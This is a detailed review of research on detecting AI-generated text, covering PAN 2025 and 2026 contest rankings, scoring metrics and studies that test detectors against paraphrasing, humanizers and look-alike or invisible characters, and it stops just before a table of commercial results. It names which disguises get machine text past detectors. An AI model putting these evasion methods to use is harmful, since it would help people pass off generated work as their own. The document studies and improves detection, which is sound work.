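The ranking uses the average of five measures, including AUROC and F1, which were described earlier. The Brier measure is 1 minus the average squared distance between the score and the true label, so confident mistakes lower it most. C@1 is accuracy, but it counts undecided texts as if the detector had been as accurate on them as on the others. F0.5u resembles F1, but weights a false flag four times as heavily as a missed machine text and counts undecided texts as missed.

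The organisers calculate every measure on each of about a dozen subsets, such as novels or disguised essays, and average the results. Each of the 22 texts in the smallest human-written group therefore counts as much as 43 of the 957 novel excerpts.

The mean is a poor measure of false accusations. In 2025, one team's RoBERTa labelled every human text as machine-written and still scored 0.870, because machine texts made up about 85% of the average subset. It finished above the organisers' Binoculars baseline, which wrongly flagged 26% of human texts. A program that labelled every text as machine-written would have scored about 0.8, so the useful part of the scale runs from there to 1. PAN publishes false positive rates beside the mean, but they don't affect the ranking.

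### The baselines, and how a TF-IDF classifier works

The organisers' strongest baseline was a linear support vector machine trained on TF-IDF values for 1,000 terms, each a sequence of one to four words. A term's value in a text is

count in the text × log(number of training texts / number of training texts containing the term)

Suppose "a testament to" occurs in 100 of 10,000 training texts. The natural logarithm of 10,000/100 is 4.6, so an essay that uses the phrase twice gets a value of 9.2. "The" occurs in almost every text, so its value is close to zero. The classifier adds up the weighted values and labels the text machine-written if the total is positive. Standard software also adds small corrections and scales the values so that long texts don't get larger totals. A TF-IDF classifier is as small as the simplest feature-based classifier, but it uses words and phrases as features,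 so it can learn which expressions a generator uses often.

The second baseline was Binoculars, run with two versions of Llama 3.1. The third used the compression program PPMd and measured how much space it saves by compressing two pieces of text together instead of separately.

| Baseline | Mean, validation | Mean, hidden test | AUROC, validation | AUROC, hidden test | Human texts flagged in test | Machine texts missed in test |
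|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.996 | 0.963 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.918 | 0.827 | 26.3% | 17.3% |
| Compression | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.786 | 0.644 | 79.7% | 13.7% |

On the hidden test, AUROC fell by 9 and 14 points for the two baselines that need no training on labelled texts, compared with 3 points for the TF-IDF classifier. The two baselines' mean scores hardly fell, probably because many subsets consisted mostly of machine-generated text, which raised the means.

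### The 2025 ranking by type of detector

Twenty-four teams entered. Macko (2025) won with a mean of 0.989, six points ahead of second place. Its detector was Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned by a method that trains only small additions to the network. Such a model needs about 7 trillion multiply-adds to read a 512-token essay, roughly 150 times as many as RoBERTa.

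The table sets the winner beside other entries and the baselines:

| Place | Detector | Mean | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuned Qwen3-14B | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 2 | Neural network on graphs of sentence structure | 0.929 | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| 3 | Fine-tuned Qwen and ModernBERT together | 0.928 | 0.5% | 12.0% |
| 5 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.924 | 3.5% | 10.7% |
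| 7 | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.922 | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| – | TF-IDF baseline | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| 10 | Classifiers on language-model embeddings, or a fine-tuned language model | 0.916 | 1.1% | 14.2% |
| 13 | Syntactic, structural and word-frequency features | 0.901 | 2.9% | 16.2% |
| 15 | Stylistic features from spaCy | 0.897 | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| 20 | 40 common words and word pairs, 15 punctuation features | 0.885 | 23.4% | 11.6% |
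| 23 | DistilBERT with five stylistic features | 0.831 | 72.9% | 5.7% |
| 24 | Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.751 | 15.7% | 29.8% |

Jimeno-Gonzalez's team submitted the lightweight entry that placed 13th. It measured the share of function words, sentence and word length, parts of speech and word frequencies, passed these features to a random forest, XGBoost and a support vector machine, and combined their predictions with a logistic regression. The spaCy entry added about half a million training texts from other collections and did no better.

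No entry that relied on hand-crafted features beat the TF-IDF baseline. The second-placed detector comes closest to an exception, since it takes explicit grammatical relations as input, but a neural network learns how to use them. Six fine-tuned transformers scored above the baseline, five of them by less than a point. Bevendorff and colleagues count eight teams that beat it, but one of those, "hello-world", matches it to the third decimal in every column and was almost certainly the baseline itself. The fourth-placed team probably earned its rank with a simpler model than its own method, which tracks how strongly each word correlates with the label, because the task page lists the team's best program as "fine-roberta".

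These systems have nearly equal mean scores but differ widely in how often they wrongly flag human writing. On 900 human-written essays like PAN's texts, the third-placed pair of transformers would flag about 5, Jimeno-Gonzalez's lightweight feature-based entry 26, and the TF-IDF baseline about 95. The baseline still ranks above Jimeno-Gonzalez's entry on the mean score.

The fine-tuned transformers ranged from first place to last. The third-placed detector included ModernBERT, and the worst used ModernBERT alone.

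### What happened to the scores above 0.99

Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy (2025), in *Team Advacheck at PAN*, trained DeBERTa to predict a text's genre and its generator's family along with the human-or-machine label. They reported a mean score of 99.95% on the validation texts, but the model scored 92.4% on the hidden test, about 150 times as far from a perfect score.

Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2025), in *Unibuc*, gave a language model's embeddings to four classical classifiers, which voted on each text. In the team's own experiments, the vote reached an F1 of about 99.4%, comparable with fine-tuning the language model. The team's better system scored 0.905 on the hidden test, well below 99.4%, though the ranking doesn't show whether that system was the vote or the fine-tuned model.

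Validation scores on these texts therefore could not help teams choose between good detectors. Averaging over subsets exaggerates the fall in scores, because it gives the small, hard groups as much weight as the novels, but the winner's score was averaged the same way. Macko had replaced letters in some of the training texts with lookalikes from other alphabets, and had picked the final model by its performance on 2,000 texts from 18 other detection collections. Choosing a model on outside material takes little compute and is open to any team, and it may have mattered as much as the model's 14 billion parameters.

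### Disguised texts

The organisers disguised some machine essays by prompting GPT-4o and o1 to write like a seven-year-old, begin every sentence with an alliteration, use Japanese word order, or ignore 200 random words at the end of the prompt. They also raised the randomness of DeepSeek-R1's word choice and ran some texts through DIPPER, a paraphrasing program.

DIPPER hid machine authorship best, but its success means little because it often produced strings of punctuation or near-gibberish. The seven-year-old prompt came second and got past the detectors in most cases. Japanese word order had a medium effect, and the alliterations, random words and extra randomness had almost none. Macko's detector missed 42% of the DIPPER texts and was unaffected by the other methods.

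The three effective disguises worked even better against the ten best detectors than against all the detectors taken together. Bevendorff and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting. Another possible reason is that several of the weaker detectors flag nearly everything as AI-generated, including most human texts, and so catch disguised essays too.

The human texts also included essays from an earlier authorship study, in which volunteers described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their personal style. The detectors still mostly recognised these essays as human. The detectors, even the TF-IDF baseline, also had little trouble identifying the o1 texts, although the organisers' previous work had found o1 much harder to detect.

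A sister workshop, ELOQUENT, invited other teams to write texts that would fool PAN's detectors. They worked from summaries of 22 human texts. Averaged over all the detectors, the share of machine texts that went undetected was:

| Method | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "En-Hi-En" version 2 (apparently English to Hindi and back) | 62.5% |
| Translation and back-translation with Qwen3-8B | 60.9% |
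| GPT-2 | 46.5% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 42.8% |
| Writing as an invented person | 8.1% |

Most detectors scored only 0.7 to 0.8 on the ELOQUENT subset, which pulled down their final means. (Early drafts of the results gave much lower scores for every team because of a calculation error on this subset.)

On average, the detectors flagged 15% of ELOQUENT's human texts. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute this entirely to two texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. That can't be right, because two texts out of 22 are only 9%, even if every detector flagged both. Still, the treaty extract shows that detectors can mistake formal, formulaic human prose for machine-generated text.

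### Six degrees of collaboration

The second subtask in 2025 dropped the choice between human and machine. Detectors had to sort texts into six categories:

- fully human-written
- human-written, then polished by a machine
- machine-written, then reworded by a machine to sound human
- begun by a person and continued by a machine
- deeply mixed, with human and machine parts
- machine-written, then edited by a person

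The organisers supplied 288,918 training texts and tested on 140,756, many of them student essays and peer reviews. They ranked the teams by *macro recall*, the share of each category's texts classified correctly, averaged over the categories. Guessing would score 17%. Macko won again, this time with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3, which reached 64.5% and a macro F1 of 0.65. The organisers' fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 48.3% and an F1 of 0.48. Its macro recall on the development texts had been 68.7%, 20 points higher than on the hidden test.

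None of the systems that the organisers describe relied on hand-crafted features alone, so the ranking shows how hard the task is for transformers but does not directly measure feature-based classifiers. The closest to a light method used running totals of word statistics and got an F1 of 0.52. Marchitan and colleagues combined the layers of a transformer and scored 0.43, below the baseline.

The task is difficult partly because only 1,368 training texts, under 0.5%, were machine drafts that a person had edited, compared with 95,398 polished human texts. Another part of the difficulty can't be solved by any detector. Some test texts count as "machine-polished" even though the language model was told to change just 1% of the words, which is five words in a 500-word essay. A school that permits help with grammar but forbids generated drafts would need a detector to make these distinctions,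 and the best system got about a quarter of all the texts wrong.

### The 2026 contest

Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) announced in *Overview of PAN 2026* that the collaboration subtask would not return. PAN added tasks on watermarks and on the reasoning of language models. The human-or-machine contest kept the same rules, and PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) again promised new models and unknown ways of disguising text.

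The teams presented their systems at the CLEF conference in Jena from 21 to 24 September 2026. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, prints the ranking, with the 2025 winner run again as a baseline:

| Place | Entry | AUROC | F1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | suspiciously-coherent | 0.989 | 0.976 | 0.975 |
| 2 | DACTYL, calibrated ModernBERT-large | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.974 |
| 3 | plagiarism-detector-com | 0.997 | 0.955 | 0.968 |
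| – | 2025 winner | 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.968 |
| 4 | dsgt-pan-26 | 0.981 | 0.907 | 0.921 |
| 7 | writerslogic-inc, features with DeBERTa and TF-IDF | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.887 |
| – | Compression baseline | 0.783 | 0.865 | 0.814 |
| 10 | ikr3 | 0.814 | 0.856 | 0.797 |
| – | "Machine" for every text | 0.500 | 0.856 | 0.728 |

A year-old detector still came within a point of first place, and only two entries clearly beat it. The means aren't strictly comparable with those of 2025, because the scores in the last row look more like results from a single pool of texts, three quarters of them machine-written, than an average over subsets. The ranking omits the TF-IDF and Binoculars baselines, so it doesn't show whether a detector based on word frequencies would have done as well. Three of the 13 ranked entries have almost the same F1 as the program that always answers "machine", which means they flagged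 almost every human text as machine-written. One of them, ikr3, had an AUROC of 0.814, so its ranking of the texts was usable despite its bad threshold.

The 2025 test was a poor guide to how Thorat's two transformers would score on the 2026 test. Both learned from the same 1.17 million texts, which small BERT models had screened for misleading examples. On the 2025 test, DeBERTa-large scored 0.977 and ModernBERT-large 0.924. On the 2026 test, DeBERTa scored 0.882 and ModernBERT 0.960, or 0.974 after an extra step that adjusted its scores. DeBERTa's AUROC in 2026 was 0.989, so it ranked the texts almost perfectly, but it lost points at the 0.5 threshold, mostly by missing machine texts. A team that chose DeBERTa for its score of 0.993 on the 2025 validation texts would have finished around eighth.

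The seventh-placed entry, *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026), is the best evidence on hand-crafted features in 2026. It combined 44 of them, including readability and several measures of vocabulary, with TF-IDF classifiers and a DeBERTa model. Condrey left out any feature tied to a particular generator or genre, and credits this choice for the system's balanced results. But the same system had scored 0.979 on the 2025 test, and there is no version without the features for comparison. Condrey submitted 11 configurations of the same trained models. One had an AUROC of 0.880, almost as high as the best configuration's 0.891, but a mean of only 0.603.

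Condrey also entered the new task on reasoning, one part of which asks whether a person or an AI wrote a worked solution. All the training solutions were about mathematics, while 84% of the test solutions came from other fields, mostly business. Some features that had separated the classes well in training were therefore useless on the test. One checked for the heading "Final Answer", which appeared in 93.6% of the training texts and none of the test texts. Condrey removed such features and added seven general measures of vocabulary that can be calculated for any text. These measures raised the macro F1 by 17 points on the validation texts but only one point on the test, where the feature-based classifier finished at 0.69.

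Condrey's winning system instead had two chatbots, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify each text, and used the feature-based classifier only when they disagreed. It scored 0.85, although neither chatbot was given any labelled examples.

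## What rewriting does to each kind of detector

In the PAN contests, some ways of disguising AI-generated text got past most detectors, and others made almost no difference. An edit can mislead a detector only if it changes something the detector measures, and feature-based classifiers and transformers measure different things. An unusual character can change how a tokenizer splits the text without changing sentence lengths, while a paraphrase can change both the tokens and the sentence lengths.

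### How an edit reaches the features and the tokens

The sandwich passage from the first section has 28 words, 21 of them distinct. The table shows how small edits change three of the passage's features. A *look-alike* is a letter from another alphabet that resembles a Latin one, and an *invisible character* has no width, so readers don't notice either one.

| Edit | Type-token ratio | Standard deviation of sentence length | Mean word length |
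|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| One "sandwich" misspelled | 0.79 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| One "sandwich" replaced by "lunch" | 0.79 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| A look-alike letter in two of the four "the"s | 0.79 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Invisible characters between the letters | 0.75 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Long sentence cut in two before "and" | 0.75 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

A program that counts distinct words treats a misspelled "sandwich" as a new word, and a "the" with a foreign letter in it as another, so the vocabulary looks richer than it is. Mady and colleagues warn that odd characters inflate several of their features in this way, including vocabulary richness and entropy. None of the spelling edits affects sentence length, but one extra full stop more than halves its standard deviation, partly because the passage is so short. Most features are averages or ratios, so a handful of edits would hardly change them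 in a 400-word essay.

A transformer's tokenizer breaks unfamiliar words into several tokens. Mady and colleagues found that replacing letters with look-alike characters multiplied the number of tokens by 3.4 for BERT, 4.0 for RoBERTa and 4.1 for DeBERTa. The network then receives sequences that hardly ever occur in ordinary text. It also receives less of the essay, since RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens covers fewer than 100 words at four times the usual number of tokens.

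Paraphrasing changes sentence boundaries, word choice and token sequences together. Most paraphrasing programs are language models, so the new text is still machine text, with patterns that a detector may recognise. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), Mistral-7B rewrote machine texts to sound more human. Their vocabulary became more varied, which could push a measure such as the type-token ratio towards the human side, yet RoBERTa's scores mostly stayed high. This is weak evidence that RoBERTa is robust to paraphrasing, because the same model flagged 76.3% of formal human texts at its default threshold, and a detector that flags most texts will also flag most rewritten ones.

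### RAID, edit by edit

To test detectors against edits, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a collection of more than six million texts by 11 language models in eight kinds of writing, and applied 11 types of edit, from added spaces to paraphrasing. The edits easily fooled the 12 detectors they tested, as did unfamiliar generators and changes in how a model picked its words.

Eight months later, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) described a contest on RAID in which the two best teams scored 99.3% on unedited texts and 97.7% on edited ones. But every generator and subject in the hidden test texts also appeared in the public part of RAID, so teams could train on them.

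Mady and colleagues' eight DeBERTa detectors, trained with and without features on cleaned or uncleaned texts, show which edits do the damage. The table gives detection rates at 1% false positives on test texts that nobody had cleaned, first for the detector with features and then for the one without:

| Edit | Trained on cleaned texts: with / without features | Trained on texts as found: with / without features |
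|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% / 95.3% | 95.8% / 97.2% |
| Misspellings | 88.5% / 95.7% | 95.8% / 97.5% |
| Extra spaces | 86.0% / 95.3% | 95.5% / 97.2% |
| Synonyms | 83.0% / 93.3% | 94.7% / 97.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 75.9% / 82.8% | 90.1% / 88.9% |
| Look-alikes | 32.8% / 11.0% | 89.7% / 85.8% |
| Invisible characters | 10.9% / 1.1% | 83.3% / 73.8% |

Misspellings and extra spaces have little effect on detection. Look-alike and invisible characters left detectors trained on cleaned texts almost unable to identify AI-generated text. Cleaning had turned the edited copies into duplicates of the originals, so the detectors had not been trained on such characters.

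The features helped most against look-alike and invisible characters, and the gap is larger still at 5% false positives. After training on cleaned texts, the detector with features caught 88% of the texts with look-alikes, compared with 43% for the detector without features. For invisible characters, the rates were 37% and 6%. These two edits account for nearly all of the features' one clear win in the earlier comparison. Sentence length and punctuation probably survive when the edits disrupt the tokens. Mady and colleagues trained each version only once, and three runs of another version differed by almost 11 points at the strict threshold. The small gaps in the table therefore mean little, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points.

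Cleaning the test texts makes this precaution unnecessary. After cleaning, the detector without features that was trained on unaltered texts caught 97.0% of texts with either trick, the same share as for unedited texts. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, look-alike characters got texts past RoBERTa in 41% of cases before cleaning and 2% after. The cleaning program needs no training and takes almost no time to run.

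Cleaning can't undo a paraphrase. With cleaned test texts, the same detector's score fell 7.4 points after paraphrasing, from 97.0% to 89.6%. The matching detector with features fell 4.9 points, from 95.3% to 90.4%. Across the four pairs, the detector with features lost less in three and the same amount in the fourth, but it scored higher after paraphrasing in only two, by about a point.

### Five features and a commercial paraphraser

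Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, compared a very small feature-based classifier with a fine-tuned RoBERTa and Binoculars under the same paraphrasing attack. They also tested every combination of the three. The small classifier was a random forest that used five features: average word length, vocabulary variety, punctuation frequency, the standard deviation of sentence length and the share of very common words such as "the".

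The texts came from a 2025 contest whose test collections differed from its training collections. Shportko and Verbitsky ran 201 of the machine texts through GPTinf, a commercial humanizer, and added 201 unaltered human texts.

| Detector | F1 before | F1 after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features | 0.721 | 0.668 | 0.053 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.099 |
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 | 0.196 |
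| Features and RoBERTa | 0.764 | 0.651 | 0.113 |
| Features and Binoculars | 0.804 | 0.634 | 0.170 |
| RoBERTa and Binoculars | 0.764 | 0.577 | 0.188 |
| All three | 0.806 | 0.672 | 0.135 |

They report that the features showed almost no loss and that RoBERTa held up best of the three single detectors. The claim about RoBERTa contradicts their own figures, in which it lost nearly twice as much as the features. The claim about the features needs closer examination.

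The "before" scores come from about 73,000 texts and the "after" scores from 402, so the loss reflects both the humanizer's effect and any difference between the full collection and the small sample. Scoring the same 201 machine texts before they went through the humanizer would have isolated its effect. With 402 texts, a score near 0.66 is also uncertain by about five points either way, which is as large as the features' whole loss.

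It also matters which F1 this is, and Shportko and Verbitsky don't say. If it is the F1 for machine texts, a program that answers "AI" every time would score 2 × 201/(2 × 201 + 201) = 0.667 on their balanced set. The features, at 0.668, would then be no better than that program, and RoBERTa would be slightly worse. If it is macro F1, the same program would score only 0.333, and 0.668 would mean that the features got about one text in three wrong, which is still too many for a school to want to use them.

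The differences between the detectors after paraphrasing are also uncertain. Shportko and Verbitsky ran 21 pairwise tests with a corrected significance threshold of 0.0048. The smallest p-value was 0.0126, for Binoculars against the full combination, so no difference was significant. The p-value for the features against RoBERTa was 0.45. The results do suggest that Binoculars is the most fragile of the three, since every combination that includes it lost more than those without it. But their broader conclusion that stronger detectors are more fragile doesn't follow, because the combination of all three had the highest score both before and after the humanizer.

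### A small loss from a lower start

Tasnim and Khondoker (2026) report an even smaller loss in *Robust detection of AI-generated text using stylometric-semantic modeling*. They trained LightGBM, a decision-tree method similar to XGBoost, on stylistic features and a transformer's embeddings. Paraphrasing lowered the model's F1 by 2.52%. Its accuracy before paraphrasing was 80.98% on a balanced set, so it already misclassified nearly one text in five.

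Word count was its most informative feature by far, which may explain the stability, because a paraphrase usually stays close to the length of the original. When Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four language models rewrite their own texts, the new versions kept 89% of the words on average. Such a rewrite will hardly affect a detector that relies on length, but a student could mislead it by asking for a different length, without rewriting anything.

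The size of a loss is therefore a poor guide to which detector to choose. A detector that had learned nothing would lose nothing.

### The same edits on human texts

Nearly all of these tests edit the machine texts and leave the human ones alone. Human texts get edited too. People correct grammar with software, change the formatting, and may paste in invisible characters without knowing it. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, applied RAID's 11 edits to both sides. They sampled 1,440 human and 720 machine texts and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unedited human texts. The table gives the share of machine texts caught, followed by the share of human texts flagged:

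| Detector | Unedited | Paraphrased | Synonyms | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% / 1% | 68% / 14% | 30% / 0% | 80% / 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 69% / 1% | 59% / 20% | 22% / 0% | 6% / 2% |
| Average log-probability under GPT-Neo | 21% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 9% / 0% | 95% / 98% |
| RADAR | 24% / 1% | 21% / 3% | 16% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| RoBERTa trained on HC3 | 23% / 1% | 19% / 7% | 17% / 1% | 0% / 0% |

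Invisible characters made the two trained transformers classify every text as human. The plain log-probability detector instead flagged almost every text as AI-generated, probably because a regular run of invisible characters is easy for a language model to predict. Its AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.996 in the usual one-sided test, where only the AI texts contain the characters, but was 0.576 when the human texts contained them too.

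Fast-DetectGPT ranked unedited texts more accurately with two Falcon models than with GPT-Neo, but it handled invisible characters worse, flagging 99.9% of the human texts that contained them as AI-generated.

The synonym results are another reason to list each detector's loss and final score in separate columns. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms barely changed the trained transformers' AUROC, but it cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. Shill and Nandi explain that swapping likely words for less likely ones removes what a probability-based detector measures. Binoculars still caught nearly twice as many of the altered texts as either transformer, because the transformers' detection rates were so low to begin with.

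The RoBERTa in this table is the public detector released with HC3, whose human answers often have stray spaces before punctuation. Adding extra spaces between words cut its detection rate from 23% to zero. Its AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.07, so a machine text with extra spaces outscored an unedited human text in only 7 of 100 pairs. RADAR's results barely changed. The added spaces differ from HC3's, but RoBERTa's drop fits the suspicion that detectors trained on HC3 treat odd spacing as a sign of a human author.

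Removing invisible characters restored every detector to its original performance. Replacing look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs returned detection to between 86% and 104% of its original level. A much longer official list did more harm than good, because it altered 15% of RAID's unedited texts and increased false accusations by four of the nine detectors.

Shill and Nandi tested no feature-based classifier, but the sandwich example suggests how one would respond. Invisible characters wouldn't change the score of a classifier that measured only sentence length and punctuation, but they would distort the score of one that used mean word length, for both human and machine texts. A paraphrasing program that made everyone's sentences more uniform would make human writing look machine-generated, and only a two-sided test would reveal this.

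### Rewriting a person's text

Perrone and Romano tested rewrites of machine text and rewrites of human text separately. They took 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages) and had four open language models each produce three texts for each: a new text on the same topic, a rewrite of that new text, and a rewrite of the human text. At the threshold used, each detector flagged 1% of the original human texts.

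| Detector | Machine text | Machine text, rewritten | Human text, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |
| RoBERTa, older detector | 1.9% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| BERT, older detector | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Having the same model rewrite its text hardly hid that text from the three working detectors. This was a mild test because the prompts called only for a fluent rewrite, with no instruction to sound human, whereas humanizers are designed to evade detection. The two older detectors, from an earlier study, failed on everything, so a small change between columns can also come from a detector that never worked.

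Perrone and Romano think a detector should catch rewritten human text, so they treat the 12% to 31% flagged in the last column as a failure to detect it. A teacher who allows students to polish their own work would treat the same figures as false accusation rates, and no threshold can satisfy both views. Shill and Nandi's second collection gives similar figures for human texts polished by a language model, with Binoculars flagging 14% and RADAR 9% at thresholds meant to flag 1%.

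Rewriting also changed the human texts more than the machine texts. The rewritten human texts kept 80% of their original length, and their edit distance, the share of tokens that would have to change to turn one version into the other, was about 0.60, compared with 0.35 for machine text. Some of the gap between the last two columns may therefore come from heavier rewriting, as Perrone and Romano acknowledge. The shorter length and largely new vocabulary would be a big shift for a feature-based classifier, but the study didn't include one.

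Detectors that score high on RAID can still do poorly on this kind of rewriting. Mady and colleagues ran public detectors from RAID's leaderboard on HC3 Plus's translations, summaries and paraphrases. MELD, the best of them, caught 99.8% of RAID's machine texts at a 5% false positive rate but had a balanced accuracy of 66.9% on HC3 Plus. On the same two measures, ADAL scored 96.3% and 44.9%, the second of which is worse than guessing. Mady and colleagues' own detector scored 99.0% and 83.5%, but it had the advantage of training on other parts of HC3 Plus.

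### Turning up the strength

Rewriting is a matter of degree, and Zheng (2026), in *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?*, measured detection at several strengths. The test used 1,000 Chinese passages and a fine-tuned BERT detector:

| Rewriting strength | Machine texts that passed as human | Similarity of meaning to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 30.1% | 0.948 |
| 5.5 | 36.8% | 0.947 |
| 6.0 | 52.6% | 0.942 |
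| 6.5 | 79.7% | 0.935 |
| 7.0 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

The similarity score, which compares embeddings from a language model, hardly changes, but readers saw a bigger difference. Four native speakers rated 100 passages at each of the two strongest settings, 6.5 and 7.0, on a scale from 1 to 5. At the higher setting, their rating for sounding human rose from 3.54 to 3.96, and their rating for preserving the content fell from 4.08 to 3.68. A writer who tries to escape the detector this way ends up with a less accurate text, and a similarity score above 0.9 doesn't prove that the meaning survived.

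The rewriting system was trained partly on this detector's scores, so its success here is expected. At the strongest setting, three detectors that weren't used in training each passed at least 99% of its texts as human. The result for one of them is weak evidence, because it also passed 77% of texts rewritten by an ordinary chatbot. Another passed only 7% of those, so its failure is stronger evidence that the system can evade detectors it wasn't trained against.

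Zheng also showed that a whole document's score can be steered to a target. With a target of 30% AI-generated, 50 long documents averaged 30.5%. Such a percentage reflects the style of the current wording and can't establish how much of the work a person did.

Repeated paraphrasing has a similar effect. *PADBen* (2025) reports that detectors with over 90% accuracy on direct output from language models fail badly on text that has been paraphrased several times. Training a language model to write more like people can also make its text harder to detect. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues, 2025) found that such training lowered the scores of both a classifier on linguistic features and a RoBERTa model trained on the same texts.

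### Training on reworded texts

One obvious defence is to train the detector on reworded texts too. Mady and colleagues tried this with an earlier version of their detector, which has "ConPara" in its name for this reason. They had a small language model paraphrase part of the training texts and kept only paraphrases with a similarity score of at least 0.85. In some versions they also trained the network to give a text and its paraphrase similar internal representations, and human and machine texts different ones.

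| Training | HC3 Plus, harder texts | MAGE | RAID, detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrases | 84.0% | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| Added paraphrases | 84.5% | 90.4% | not tested |
| Added paraphrases and matched representations | 84.4% | 89.3% | 95.9% |

The first two columns of scores are balanced accuracy. With the paraphrases, the score rose by half a point on HC3 Plus, which is within the variation between training runs, and fell by 2.8 points on MAGE, which means about 40% more errors. Mady and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to treat a text and its paraphrase as the same becomes less sensitive to subtle differences in style between human and machine writing. They left both techniques out of the final detector.

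That detector's training data still included some paraphrases, because RAID's public part contains them. This probably explains part of its 89.6% detection rate on RAID's paraphrases, which come from the same collection. When Mady and colleagues increased the training set about sixfold with the rest of RAID's public texts, detection on the hidden test rose by half a point at 1% false positives, but detection on MAGE fell by 3.4 points.

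Paraphrasing a suspect text before checking it doesn't help detection either. Shill and Nandi paraphrased each text five times and scored the paraphrases with Fast-DetectGPT, reasoning that someone evading detection can't control what a paraphraser will produce. AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 when the machine texts were undisguised, and from 0.96 to 0.77 when they had already been paraphrased.

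## Commercial detectors and the effect of more training data

Most of the transformer detectors in the earlier sections were trained on public datasets whose machine-generated texts came from models of 2023 or earlier. Their poor results on new text could mean that transformers generalise badly, or that these detectors had too little varied and recent training data. Companies that sell detectors have much more text than most academic teams, so their products' results offer some evidence about which explanation is right.

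### The Chicago comparison

In August 2025, University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa on the same texts (*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*). They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of about the same length.

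The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over the four generators, and then the worst results after Jabarian and Imas had tuned a separate threshold for each type of text:

| Detector | Human texts flagged at 0.5 | Machine texts missed at 0.5 | Human texts flagged, worst text type, tuned | Machine texts missed, worst case, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
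| GPTZero | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 18.7% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| Open RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.1% | 77.8% | 51.0% |

Jabarian and Imas rank Pangram clearly first. At the 0.5 threshold its lead over GPTZero is small because, although GPTZero flagged about 14 human passages, it missed fewer machine texts than Pangram from three of the four generators. The results with tuned thresholds are less useful to a buyer because Jabarian and Imas chose each threshold on the test texts, picking the value with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. Pangram's tuned threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels.

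The open detector is the RoBERTa that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, so on some types of text it did worse than guessing. This is weak evidence about RoBERTa as an architecture, because Baidya and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained on ChatGPT's answers, kept an AUROC of 0.97 on a collection it had not trained on. The Chicago study compares recent commercial products with a detector trained on the output of a 2019 generator, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the training data and how much from the network.

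Some of the human passages may also have been in the vendors' training data. They come from public sources such as Project Gutenberg, Amazon and Yelp, and Pangram's developers think it likely that commercial detectors train on common public datasets. A detector trained on a novel labelled "human" is unlikely to flag it. The machine texts were new, so this would affect only the false positive rates.

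### Short passages, a humanizer and a cap on false positives

Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately, about 160 human ones and as many from each generator. They left out OriginalityAI because it returned no score for some of the short texts. Pangram flagged at most 2.5% of the human passages of any type, GPTZero 3.3% and RoBERTa 49%. Pangram missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but the error rates are all multiples of one ninth, which implies that there were only nine passages and Pangram missed two. At least one of the short machine texts is easy to tell from human reviews and blog posts, a printed sample in which Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write a joke.

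They then ran every machine passage through a humanizer called StealthGPT. Depending on the generator and type of text, Pangram missed 0% to 5% of the rewritten passages, OriginalityAI 2% to 21%, GPTZero 26% to 77% and RoBERTa 15% to 95%. StealthGPT didn't always preserve the meaning. In one printed sample, it changed a bill's failure in a state senate vote to "a recent court loss".

Jabarian and Imas also propose that institutions compare detectors at a false positive rate chosen in advance, which they call a policy cap. With a cap of 0.5%, which would allow four or five false flags among 900 human essays, the results were:

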